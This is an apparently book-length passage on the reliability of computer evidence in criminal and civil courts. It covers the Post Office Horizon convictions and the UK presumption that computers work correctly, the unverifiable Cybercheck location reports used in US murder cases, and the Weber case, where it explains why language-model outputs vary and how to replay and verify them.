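A defendant could try to get these records through disclosure, the prosecution's duty to hand over material that might undermine its case or help the defence. If the prosecution withholds something, the defence can ask the court to order its release, but must give reasonable cause to believe that the material exists and should be disclosed. A sub-postmaster who had never heard of the Known Error Log could hardly ask for it, and the evidence that would have justified a request was largely in the withheld records themselves. In most cases the Post Office was the alleged victim, the investigator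 and the prosecutor, so it made the initial decision about what was relevant.

Even a defendant who knew roughly what to ask for could fail. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, had a computer expert, and her lawyers repeatedly pressed for Horizon data. The judges refused to halt the case, and in 2010 a jury convicted her of theft. Lee Castleton, from Bridlington, defended a civil claim without a lawyer and lost, and the Post Office's legal costs bankrupted him.

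### How much the presumption mattered

Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* uses the Misra and Castleton cases to show how hard it is to prove a computer wrong. But its author knows of no case against a sub-postmaster in which anyone quoted the presumption, so it is difficult to blame the convictions on the presumption alone. It may still have spared prosecutors from preparing proof that nobody would demand. It also matched what many judges already believed. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords about June Tooby, who used Capture, the Post Office's earlier accounting program. She explained to a judge why she thought the computer was wrong, and he dismissed the idea out of hand (Parallel Parliament).

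Section 69 did not prevent every such case either. In the same speech, Beamish described a Northumberland postmistress whom the Post Office prosecuted in 1998, two years before the repeal took effect. She received the letter overturning her conviction in February 2026. After *Shephard*, a prosecutor could satisfy section 69 with a witness who knew how the system normally ran but might know nothing of its faults. Any new rule therefore has to specify what counts as proof as well as who must provide it.

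A dishonest or careless prosecutor is a further problem. When the government opened its review of the presumption in January 2025, it acknowledged that no change would protect against a party that misleads the court about its computer evidence, as National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct* reports. A rule about what evidence a jury may hear also doesn't help defendants who plead guilty, as many sub-postmasters did, often to false accounting after the prosecution agreed to drop a theft charge.

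### Overturning the convictions

The sub-postmasters gained access to the error logs by suing together. In *Bates v Post Office Ltd (No 6: Horizon Issues)*, a civil case that 555 of them brought, both sides' experts examined the Known Error Log and the incident records, which the Post Office had resisted disclosing. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts on numerous occasions. He also found that the version in use until 2010 had not been remotely robust.

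He also found that Fujitsu staff could remotely insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had denied this for years. Remote access would have mattered to the defence even in a branch where no bug appeared, because if other people could change the accounts, an entry under the sub-postmaster's name did not prove that the sub-postmaster had made it.

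The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose what it knew. The Post Office had treated each shortfall as a real loss, which in effect required defendants to prove that no money was missing. Appeals were still slow, and by early 2024 the courts had overturned only about a hundred convictions. Parliament then quashed most of the rest through the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which became law on 24 May 2024. The Act applied to England, Wales and Northern Ireland; Scotland passed its own.

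These measures did not cover everyone. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters with support from the Post Office, and the 2024 Act excluded them. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported that reviews of those cases were still moving slowly in July 2026. Capture users were also waiting. In March 2026, Beamish told the Lords that the first Capture conviction was going to the Court of Appeal and that the Post Office was opposing the appeal, though the government had already agreed to compensate Capture's victims. The convicted woman had died, and her elderly husband was pursuing the case (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)).

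### What might replace the presumption

From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on whether the presumption was fit for purpose, how hard it was to rebut and what should replace it. The ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including the output of AI, accounting programs and automated fraud detection. It wanted to exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages, photographs, breathalyser readouts and reports extracted from mobile phones.

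The last of those exclusions is hard to defend. Forensic software has to interpret a phone's databases before it can display a message or a search in an extraction report. SWGDE's hypothetical browser-history tool, which turned one search into 75, made its mistake at this stage. A defendant facing such a report would still have to prove the tool wrong.

In *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (2025), Lawal, Paul and colleagues, five legal academics, proposed moving the burden to the prosecution. They also proposed a different division of technology, into three tiers with different levels of scrutiny: complex probabilistic systems, semi-automated tools, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules. The DNA programs in the New Jersey cases would presumably belong to the first tier, and a breathalyser to the last.

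The Law Society, which represents solicitors, argued that courts should not assume computers are working correctly. It said that whoever relies on a system should demonstrate its reliability through assurance, regular review and disclosure of the technical standards it meets. For AI, the society also wanted certification against international standards. Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill* reproduces the February 2026 Lords debate in which a peer read out these passages.

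Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and human rights lawyer, prompted that debate with an amendment that would have restored section 69 word for word. She argued that the presumption in effect reversed the criminal burden of proof in some cases, and that a lone defendant could not look inside the "black box" (Parallel Parliament).

### The cost of proving that every device works

Successive governments resisted such changes on practical grounds. Viscount Camrose, a Conservative minister, told the Lords in April 2024 that almost all criminal cases relied on computer evidence to some extent, so a change to the burden of proof could impede prosecutors. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, speaking for the Labour government that December, warned of unnecessary delays. In the February 2026 debate, recorded by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, quoted both ministers and asked how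 computer evidence could remain "above the law" if it was so pervasive.

Baroness Levitt, the justice minister replying for the government, accepted that the presumption could create an enormous obstacle for defendants. But she feared that restoring section 69 would bring the criminal courts "to a standstill". The section would cover text messages, medical records, driver-licensing printouts and police records of past convictions, as well as bank software. She could see a stronger case for a narrower rule, limited to convictions based solely or mainly on computer evidence (Westminster Brief).

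When the Lords returned to the subject in March, Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who had campaigned with Beamish, cited a letter in which Levitt herself had described stricter rules abroad. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He pointed out that these countries' criminal courts had not come to a standstill (Parallel Parliament). A short summary of foreign rules is weak evidence of how they work in practice, but it does count against the prediction of a standstill.

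A second amendment, which Chakrabarti moved in March 2026, answered the practical objection more directly. It would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence in any of three situations: nobody challenged it, the court thought that nobody reasonably could, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Most text messages and licensing records would be admitted under the first without extra work. The second leaves a gap, because the judge who dismissed June Tooby's explanation might well have decided that no reasonable challenge was possible. To close that gap, a court would have to give the defence access to error records before deciding whether a challenge was reasonable. The amendment left such matters to rules of court, which were to provide a "reasonable opportunity" for challenge.

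### Reform in 2026

Chakrabarti withdrew both amendments, the second after Levitt offered to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases. Arbuthnot cautiously welcomed the plan but complained that it left the presumption in place. The bill became the Victims and Courts Act 2026 that spring.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. They approved draft amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debates. The amendments are meant to make prosecutors comply with two existing sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, one on business records and the other on statements that a machine produces from information a person has supplied.

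Complying with section 129 would have done little to help a sub-postmaster. The section requires proof that the information supplied to the machine was accurate, and it expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set or calibrated. A prosecutor may therefore have to prove that a clerk typed in the right amounts, but not that the program added them up correctly.

The next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October 2026, did not include even those modest changes. The rules on hearsay, where the changes belong, were not amended, and the presumption stayed in place. Procedure rules may not be the right way to remove it anyway. At its June meeting, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for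 the common law. The presumption is also a common-law rule.

The government is reforming disclosure separately. In July 2026 it promised better technology, clearer guidance and training, and an "Intensive Disclosure Regime" for complex cases, according to a summary of *Correspondence from Sarah Sackman KC MP, Minister for Courts and Legal Services* (2026). A theft charge over £4,000 missing from one branch may not look complex enough to qualify, even when the defence depends on the error logs of a national computer system.

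## Cybercheck: location reports that nobody could reproduce

Police in the United States have used Cybercheck, a product from the Canadian company Global Intelligence. It takes a suspect's name and a few details of a crime and returns a report placing that person at a particular place and time, sometimes years in the past. The company did not keep records equivalent to the error logs that eventually reached a court and helped clear the sub-postmasters. WIRED's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024) identified 13 cases in which prosecutors intended to use Cybercheck reports at trial.

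### What a report contained

Adam Mosher, the company's founder, explained the method to an Ohio jury in 2022. Smartphone apps constantly try to connect to nearby wireless networks, and each network has a physical location. Cybercheck builds a "cyber profile" of a person from email addresses, social media accounts and similar identifiers, then combines it with those connection attempts to work out where the person was. *State v. Black* (Ohio Court of Appeals, 2024) summarises his testimony, including his claim that the method worked even for prepaid phones with no subscriber details.

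Mosher has also testified that the process is fully automated. The company says it runs more than 700 algorithms on public data alone, so police need no warrant. Its website listed broader inputs, including witness statements and digital forensic evidence, according to The Week's *Questions arise over the use of an AI crime-fighting tool*.

Cybercheck's prices started at $309 a case. Mosher said it was more than 90 per cent accurate, according to a May 2024 NBC News article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The article also cites a court decision in which New York prosecutors said that nearly 300 agencies had used Cybercheck in nearly 8,000 cases by 2023. Mosher had testified in November 2022 that 345 agencies had run about 24,000 searches, so the number of customers is uncertain.

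The report on Phillip Mendoza, a murder suspect in Akron, Ohio, was three pages long. It listed the MAC addresses (unique hardware identifiers) of two wireless devices near the scene, the time at which his profile had supposedly contacted them, and an accuracy of 93.13 per cent. Global Intelligence never explained how the system had linked an email address to Mendoza or how it had determined that his profile contacted the two devices.

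Mosher has testified that Cybercheck keeps only the data it classifies as relevant, and that all of this data appears in the report. It discards everything else, including any sign that an email address belongs to another person. He told a Texas court that keeping everything would mean storing zettabytes. According to a defence filing, the material searched in one Akron case came to 1.1 petabytes, about a millionth of a zettabyte. To check a finding, a second party needs only the records behind it. A log entry for one connection attempt and copies of the web pages that link an address to a suspect would fit in an email.

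### One suspect, two dates

Akron police suspected Mendoza of a shooting on 2 August 2020 that killed a 20-month-old boy. Warrants served on Sprint and Google turned up nothing that placed his devices at the scene. Two years later, the Cybercheck report placed them there, but Mendoza's lawyer, Donald Malarcik, noticed that it gave the date as 20 August, apparently because a police employee had typed the wrong date. Cybercheck later produced a second report with the correct date. WIRED reported that the devices, the time of day and the accuracy rating were the same in both.

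The typing error was in effect an accidental test of whether the software's answer depended on the day. A report about where someone was on a given day is useful only if it does. If the software is just as likely to place a man at an address when he was elsewhere as when he was there, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the report leaves the odds of his presence unchanged.

One pair of reports cannot prove that Cybercheck always behaved like this. Global Intelligence stood by both reports, saying it was not uncommon for the same profile and device to appear at a location on another date. That would be true of a regular visitor, but it is much harder to believe that Mendoza came at exactly the same time, stayed exactly as long and contacted the same devices on two evenings 18 days apart.

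Malarcik requested a *Daubert* hearing. Two days before it was due, prosecutors in Summit County, which includes Akron, decided not to use the report. They later withdrew Cybercheck evidence in three other cases, involving four men accused of murder. Mendoza pleaded guilty in August 2024 and received a sentence of at least 15 years. His plea does not show that the report was reliable, because an unreliable method can still lead to a guilty person.

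### Two murder convictions

Two Summit County juries had already convicted men after hearing Mosher testify. One of the men was Adarus Black, who was found guilty on 8 November 2022 of killing 18-year-old Na'Kia Crawford, according to the Summit County Prosecutor's *Summit County Jury Finds Adarus Black Guilty of Murder* (2022). The police believed that Black had shot her from the passenger seat of a Camaro. Cameras had tracked the car, and witnesses had seen Black leave a party with its driver and return with him, but no witness, footage or DNA placed Black in the car. Mosher's report placed Black's and the driver's profiles near the intersection at the time of the shooting. It was the most direct evidence of Black's presence described in the appeal opinion.

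Black's lawyers had not challenged the testimony at trial, so on appeal he had to show "plain error", an obvious mistake that had affected the outcome. The Ohio Court of Appeals assumed, without deciding, that the testimony was improper, but it upheld the conviction because of the other evidence, including Black's 19 months on the run.

The second man, Salah Mahdi, lost his appeal in similar circumstances in *State v. Mahdi* (Ohio Court of Appeals, 2023). His lawyer had never requested a *Daubert* hearing. The judges held that this had not changed the result, because phone records, DNA on a shell casing and a surviving victim's identification also pointed to Mahdi.

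The phone records were less precise than that summary suggests. The murder took place at a barbershop just before 6:50 p.m. A detective's maps, based on cell tower records, placed Mahdi's phone in the area at 5:30 and somewhere else at 7:13. Mosher placed the phone near the barbershop several times between 6:30 and 6:45, using a method he said was accurate to about 25 metres. Cybercheck thus supplied a location for the minutes just before the murder, and no court has ruled on whether that location was reliable.

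### Exclusions and reversals

Javion Rankin's lawyers challenged a Cybercheck report that prosecutors gave them in May 2023, two years after his indictment for aggravated murder. They asked for the software, the algorithms and the data behind the accuracy figures, and the trial judge ordered prosecutors to provide them. Prosecutors replied that they could not obtain the algorithms. Mosher had refused to release them because they were proprietary, much as Cybergenetics had done with TrueAllele. On 21 June the judge excluded the report.

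The Ohio Court of Appeals reversed that ruling in September 2024 (*State v. Rankin*, 2024), largely because the trial judge had tried to replicate Cybercheck's results with Google searches and had put images from them in the order. The appeals court held that judges have no authority to investigate the facts themselves, and that the trial judge should instead have applied the discovery rule, which calls for the least severe sanction that serves its purpose.

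A week earlier, the Ohio Court of Appeals had reversed a similar exclusion in *State v. Carr* (2024), a case involving two brothers. The trial judge had given prosecutors only 48 hours to produce the material. The defence had neither subpoenaed Mosher nor asked for a *Daubert* hearing. In another case, Mosher had offered to spend days showing the defence's experts how the software worked, though he would not send it to them, even under a protective order. Nobody had explored that offer.

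Neither reversal endorsed Cybercheck. *Carr* also left open whether Ohio prosecutors must disclose a private vendor's files. They must disclose relevant material that is "reasonably available" to them, and the judges saw an argument that this could include the files of a company whose product exists only to help law enforcement. If those files are not covered, police can buy a finding without having to disclose the material behind it.

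In 2023, a New York judge barred Cybercheck evidence because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable or well accepted, according to NBC News. This approach leaves the burden on the side offering the evidence, so a vendor that refuses to explain its method makes the prosecution's task harder.

As of October 2024, Cybercheck had faced only one *Daubert* hearing, in Texas in January 2024. A Cybercheck report had placed the profile of a murder suspect, Sergio Cerna, in contact with a wireless printer near the scene, with a stated accuracy of 97.25 per cent. By the hearing, nobody could find the printer. The prosecutor withdrew the report halfway through, before the defence could cross-examine Mosher. In March, a jury convicted Cerna without the report.

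### What happened when people checked

Mosher told the jury in Black's trial that Cybercheck had run about 2,900 location searches since January 2021, and that only one person had turned out not to be where it indicated. To establish such a record, somebody would have had to confirm the person's whereabouts independently in every other search. Several customers had a different experience, according to WIRED:

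- Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation served a warrant on an email provider for an account named in a report, and the provider replied that the account had never existed.
- An analyst in Mississippi received information about possible suspects in a missing-child case and found it "completely false".
- A detective in Aurora, Colorado, reported that colleagues had visited a house where Cybercheck had located a router. The resident had lived there for more than 20 years and had never had a router by that name.

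The first two are the clearest errors. The Aurora router might have belonged to a neighbour, though the police could not confirm that it existed. In the case of Deshawn Coleman and Eric Farrey, two murder defendants in Akron, the report cited social media accounts that the defence's experts could not find and attributed one email address to both men. Mosher gave the report's accuracy as 98.2 per cent.

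The central claim, that a person's device had contacted a particular network, was the hardest to check. Mosher testified that a skilled investigator given one of his reports would reach the "exact same results" from public data. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation where Mosher had taken courses, reviewed the reports with a team of researchers. Lee explained that to confirm that a device had contacted a network, an analyst would need to intercept the signal or get access to the device or the network's logs, none of which are public. He and his team considered it highly unlikely that some of the information came from open sources. If they are right, another investigator could not reproduce the result by following Mosher's account.

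Mosher testified in the summer of 2023 that nobody had peer-reviewed the software, then in October that the University of Saskatchewan had. When a judge ordered him to produce the study, he sent a 47-page document from 2019 that looked like an instruction manual and listed no reviewer. The university told NBC News that it had held a research contract with the company but had not created the document, and that the research had never been peer-reviewed.

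In Colorado, Mosher told a court that he had testified in two Canadian cases involving child abuse images. Canadian authorities said he had not testified in either, and in one of them nobody had been charged. Prosecutors later moved to dismiss the Colorado case without giving a reason in the filing. A Summit County prosecutor called the matter "a lost-in-translation issue" and saw no need to investigate Mosher. By October 2024, however, the county sheriff's office had confirmed that it was investigating whether he had lied under oath.

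### The defence that a report is only a lead

Global Intelligence replied to WIRED that police and outside analysts were "manually replicating and backstopping" its reports, and that prosecutions went ahead only on evidence that agencies had gathered and verified. On this account, a report is an investigative lead, which detectives drop if nothing else supports it. A lead can come from an anonymous caller, so it does not need to meet the standards for expert evidence.

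But prosecutors also used the reports as evidence. In the Black and Mahdi trials, Mosher presented his results to the jury as an expert. When the judge excluded the report on Rankin, prosecutors said in their notice of appeal that the ruling had "destroyed" the possibility of an effective prosecution. Ohio's rules require prosecutors to certify roughly this in such appeals, so the wording may be partly a formality, but it is hard to reconcile with a report used only to find other evidence.

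Brad Gessner, chief counsel to the Summit County prosecutor, said that in the cases that went to trial, Cybercheck and the detectives had found some of the same things. Such agreement is weaker evidence when the police have already told the system what they suspect. In Mendoza's case, they entered a name, a place and a date and asked whether the system could locate him there. A positive result would match the detectives' theory whether or not the software had found anything. If the inputs also included case files, as the company's website suggested, the match would be even weaker evidence.

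The evidence can also cause harm before a court considers it. In 2023, New York State Police cited Cybercheck in the complaint charging Edward Holley with a murder committed twenty years earlier, and excluding the Cybercheck report from a trial would not undo its part in his arrest. Gomez (2024) reported in *News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police* that an investigator and Mosher had both known that local prosecutors had concerns about the evidence. The special prosecutor said in June 2024 that she had not relied on the Cybercheck evidence. The Orange County Court's *People v. Holley* lists a trial date of 3 March 2025 and concerns a separate dispute over DNA results from TrueAllele.

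### The missing original evidence

Cybercheck did not provide most of what the employee in the 02:14 case would need. Nobody outside the company had a record of the steps, a way to repeat them or a tested error rate. In Akron, though, the defence had experts, and several judges were willing to keep the reports out. The lack of original evidence was the decisive failure, because without it even a capable expert and a sympathetic judge had nothing to examine.

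Releasing the source code would have solved only part of the problem. Malarcik told WIRED that the code defence experts saw in one case was a couple of hundred lines for searching public websites, whereas Mosher had testified to a million lines. An expert with the complete program could have tested it on people whose movements were already known. But web pages change, so nobody could have repeated the August 2022 Mendoza search without the saved data. With the connection record itself, the defence could have asked the network's owner whether the record was genuine, and might not have needed the code, just as Steven Myers did not need the source code to find errors in STRmix.

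Police could also have tested Cybercheck before buying it by submitting cases whose answers they already knew and deliberately entering some wrong dates. A hundred tests at $309 each would have cost about $31,000, close to the $30,000 Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation agreed to pay for a trial contract. WIRED found little sign that agencies had asked for evidence of the company's claims.

Even a correct report could be useless without supporting evidence. Dan Eichholz, a police sergeant in Illinois, was looking for an abducted girl when Cybercheck placed her and her mother in Oregon. The report included no supporting evidence, so he could not use it to get a search warrant. A shop worker in North Carolina recognised the mother in 2023, and Eichholz then learned that the two had been living in Oregon until several months earlier.

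## A judge who reran the chatbot: Matter of Weber

Nobody outside Global Intelligence could rerun a Cybercheck search, but anyone with a web browser can use Microsoft Copilot, the chatbot at issue in *Matter of Weber* (Schopf, 2024), a New York trust dispute. The judge typed the same question into Copilot on three computers and got three different sums of money. A language model's answers can vary by chance for several reasons, and engineers can now remove most of them, but an answer that is the same every time can still be wrong.

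### The property on Cat Island

Michael Weber died in 2003, leaving a trust for his son Owen with his sister Susan as trustee. The trust received a property on Cat Island in the Bahamas, which Susan sold for $485,000 in January 2022. Owen objected that she should have sold it much earlier and invested the money. His expert, Charles Ranson, estimated the loss by assuming that a sale in 2004 would have left $250,000 to invest in the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund, a mix of shares and bonds.

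Ranson used Copilot to cross-check his calculations. At the hearing, he could not recall what he had asked it, what sources it had relied on or how it arrived at an answer. He insisted that experts in his field generally accepted such tools, but he could not name a publication to support this.

Judge Jonathan Schopf asked Copilot for the value of $250,000 invested in the same fund from 31 December 2004 through 31 January 2021. On three court computers, Copilot gave answers of $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. Schopf acknowledged that the differences were small, but thought any variation called Copilot's reliability into question.

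Schopf also asked Copilot whether it was reliable, and the reply began "you bet". But when he asked whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, it recommended having experts verify them. Schopf took this as a sign that its developers saw a need for human supervision. The answer is weak evidence of that, because a chatbot generates text about itself the same way it generates text about anything else.

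The experiment did not decide the case, because Schopf had already rejected Ranson's figures, which began more than three years before the trust owned the property and ignored the proceeds of the actual sale. Ranson had also skipped the analysis he called the industry standard, saying it was too costly. If the ruling had depended on the experiment, Owen Weber would have had a good argument on appeal, much like the one in *State v. Rankin*, an Ohio case in which the trial judge's own Google searches led to a reversal. That ruling does not bind New York courts.

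Schopf held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before introducing it, and that the evidence should go through a *Frye* hearing on general acceptance. He contrasted Copilot with the DNA software in *People v. Wakefield*, which New York's highest court had accepted after experts explained its formulas and cited peer-reviewed articles.

*Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that the case needed no special rule for AI because experts already have to explain their methods. An expert who calculates returns in a spreadsheet probably has to hand it over so that the other side can check the assumptions and the numbers, and the same duty covers questions put to a chatbot. That duty would have been enough to deal with Ranson, who had nothing to hand over. But the other side may get a different answer from a chatbot even with the expert's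 exact prompt, whereas a spreadsheet gives the same total on any computer.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and *T* is the temperature, which the operator sets. The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text and starts again.

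Suppose a model has written "$94" and only two tokens are plausible next: "9", with a score of 2, and "8", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 73 and 27 per cent. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes them 88 and 12 per cent, and raising it to 2 makes them 62 and 38 per cent. At a temperature of zero, the software skips the random draw and always takes the highest-scoring token.

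The three sums in *Weber* could differ because of sampling, or because a web search found slightly different figures on each computer. If Copilot was compounding an average annual return, a difference of 0.02 percentage points in that average would account for the whole spread. Nobody recorded how Copilot calculated each sum, so the cause is unknown.

### Rounding and other people's questions

Hosted models often give different answers to the same question even with the temperature at zero, which should make the answer the same every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained why in September 2025.

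Computers store most of the numbers in a model with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. Adding the second 4 again gives 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The correct sum is 1,008, but the machine gets either 1,000 or 1,010, depending on the order of addition.

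A model performs a vast number of such additions to produce each score. Changing their order usually affects only the last digits of the score and leaves the text the same. But if two tokens have almost the same score, the new order can change which one ranks first, and the model then continues its answer from a different word.

Thinking Machines Lab found that the programs that run language models mostly add numbers in a fixed order, even though the cores of a graphics processor (GPU) work in parallel and may finish in an unpredictable order. The cores' timing, which many engineers had blamed for varying answers, therefore rarely matters. On one GPU, a large multiplication repeated 1,000 times gave identical results.

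The main cause is batching. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects how it divides up the additions. The same question may therefore get different answers at busy and quiet times. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that the number of other requests often made a difference but their wording did not.

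Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by asking Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the engineers replaced the relevant programs with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

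Queens is part of New York City, so the first difference between the answers was not a factual disagreement. Anyone comparing runs of a forensic agent needs to decide beforehand what counts as the same finding. For the 02:14 finding, a reasonable choice would be to compare the account, file, action and time, and ignore differences in wording.

### The cost of exact repetition

The first fix was slow. A test job that took 26 seconds on the standard software took 55 with the new programs, and 42 after some improvement. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request needing an exactly repeatable answer cut a server's total output by 56 per cent, because every other request in the batch also had to use the slower programs. *LLM-42* instead generates text at full speed, checks it against the repeatable version and goes back if they differ. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the standard programs and fixes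 the size of the batch.

Repeatable output has since become much faster to produce. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that existing repeatable modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as normal operation, while their own method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. A company that runs its own model for investigations can hardly argue any more that repeatable output is too expensive, at least if its system resembles the ones they tested.

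A label such as "deterministic mode" does not guarantee identical results, however. Servers also split long prompts into pieces and reuse earlier calculations, and both can change the order in which numbers are added. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models. With one model, three of the four set-ups passed every comparison, but with another, all four failed some comparisons of every kind. Under vLLM's mode, splitting the same prompt differently changed the scores in all 90 comparisons. The tests compared raw scores down to the last bit, so the visible text may often have been the same even when a comparison failed. The researchers' own system, which is backed by a machine-checked proof, passed all 5,488 comparisons.

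Cankaya instead left the standard software alone and recorded the conditions of each run. When the hardware type, software and batch size stayed fixed, reruns matched exactly, except for some compressed models whose programs added numbers in random order. Cankaya also built an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs. In one component of a small model, it reproduced 71 million intermediate values exactly. A defence expert could use a tool like this to check a run without buying the same hardware, though nobody has yet shown that it works for the largest models.

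### Checking which model wrote the answer

A second party may also doubt that the model named in a report produced the output. Even an honest proponent may not know, because companies that host the same model can run it differently. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which some companies hosting the Kimi K2 model matched a reference version only 61 to 72 per cent of the time on a rough measure of tool use. It also describes a bug at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. Some English questions got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

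*Hawkeye* (2026) points out that the same model, prompt and random seed (the number that fixes the random draws) can give different outputs on different GPUs, which is one obstacle to checking. Karvonen and colleagues allow for this by having the checker feed the disputed text into a trusted copy of the model with the same seed, then compare each token with the one the copy would have chosen. In their tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched. When harmless rounding causes a mismatch, the two tokens usually have nearly equal scores, whereas a different model or setting produces larger gaps.

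The method almost always detected within 300 tokens, a few paragraphs of text, that a model had been compressed to 4 bits per number. An increase in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was harder to detect when the two sides used different GPUs. The checker also needs a copy of the model, so for a closed commercial service like Copilot, only the provider or somebody it trusts with the model could run the check.

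### Replay, agreement and confirmation

An exact replay repeats a run under the same conditions and compares the outputs bit by bit. *EigenAI* (2026) proposes using such replays to settle disputes about what a model produced, since both sides can check whether two outputs are identical. A replay would expose an expert who had edited or invented a chatbot's answer. But it would also reproduce any mistake by the model, like the browser-history tool's 75 searches. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a system can meet their definition of determinism and still produce the wrong output.

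Agreement over many runs measures how much a finding depends on chance. Suppose the company in the 02:14 case runs its agent 20 times on the same logs, and 18 runs name the employee's account. The observed rate is 90 per cent, but because the sample is small, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 68 to 99 per cent. If the agent's true rate were 68 per cent, a set of 20 runs would produce 18 or more matches only about once in 40 tries. With 180 matches in 200 runs, the interval narrows to about 85 to 94 per cent.

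That interval describes only how often the agent will name the account. If the backup program wrote the log entry, the 18 runs that named the account all made the same mistake. The employee's side should read the other two runs closely, since they may have found the backup schedule that the others missed.

The employee also needs to know how many times the company ran the agent. An agent that names the account in only one run out of ten has an 88 per cent chance of naming it at least once in 20 runs. The company could keep a run that named the account, delete the others and present it as the agent's finding, and an exact replay would confirm that the output was genuine.

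To check whether the agent is right, someone has to go back to the evidence with a different method, preferably one unlikely to fail in the same way. A second language model may not be different enough, because both could misread an unusual log format. A short program that lists every entry around 02:14, or an examiner who reads the backup schedule, would be a better check.

The calculation Schopf asked Copilot to do is easy to check. Total Real Returns, a website that tracks investment funds, lists the fund's yearly returns. Multiplying $250,000 by 1.0465 for 2005, by 1.1103 for 2006 and so on through 2020 gives about $833,000. These returns account for the fund's fees but not tax.

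Official figures support that result. Vanguard's *Annual Report, December 31, 2014* shows $10,000 growing to $19,568 over the previous ten years, and Vanguard's *Annual Report, December 31, 2020* gives an average return of 11.15 per cent a year over the previous five years. Combining these figures with the website's 0.36 per cent return for 2015, the year between the two periods, again gives a total of about $833,000.

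Copilot's three sums were therefore within 0.3 per cent of each other and about 14 per cent too high. Growth during January 2021 is unlikely to explain the gap, since the fund took all of that year to gain another 14 per cent. By the end of 2021, the investment would have been worth about $950,000, almost exactly what Copilot returned. Copilot may have calculated to the wrong date, or the opinion may have misprinted January 2022, the month the trustee sold the property, as January 2021.

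In either case, comparing the three answers with each other could not reveal the problem. If all three computers had returned $949,070.97, Schopf might have found Copilot more convincing without having any better reason to believe the figure. The variation was not a strong reason to reject the figure either. Courts have accepted DNA software whose results vary slightly from run to run, and in a claim of this size a spread of less than $3,000 would rarely matter, though an error of more than $100,000 would.

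### Models that change or disappear

Ranson prepared his second report in May 2024, and Schopf issued his decision that October. Microsoft could have changed the model behind Copilot in between, and neither man recorded which version he used. Even updating the surrounding software can have an effect. Cankaya found that switching between two versions of NVIDIA's programming toolkit changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5 per cent.

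For an exact replay on NVIDIA hardware, Cankaya lists five things that somebody must record:

- the type of GPU
- the exact model weights (the numbers that training produced), in the compressed or uncompressed form actually used
- how the operator divided the work among several GPUs
- the version of every piece of software involved, including any custom programs
- the number of requests in the batch at each step

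The list leaves out the sampling settings, so the archive should also include the temperature and random seed. It should contain the full prompt, including any hidden instructions the product adds, and whatever the model read during the run, such as web pages or log search results. Every run should be recorded, even those the proponent chose not to use.

Someone using a commercial chatbot can't do most of this. Ranson could have saved his prompt, the date and the answer, but only Microsoft or its suppliers could have preserved the model and logged the batch sizes. When a provider withdraws a closed model, nobody else can run it, and asking its successor the same question tests a different model.

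Investigators who expect a challenge can avoid this by using a model with public weights and storing a copy with its hash. Otherwise, they need a contract that requires the provider to keep the old model running or deposit it with a third party. The contract would have to last a long time, since the Northumberland postmistress waited more than 27 years to clear her name.

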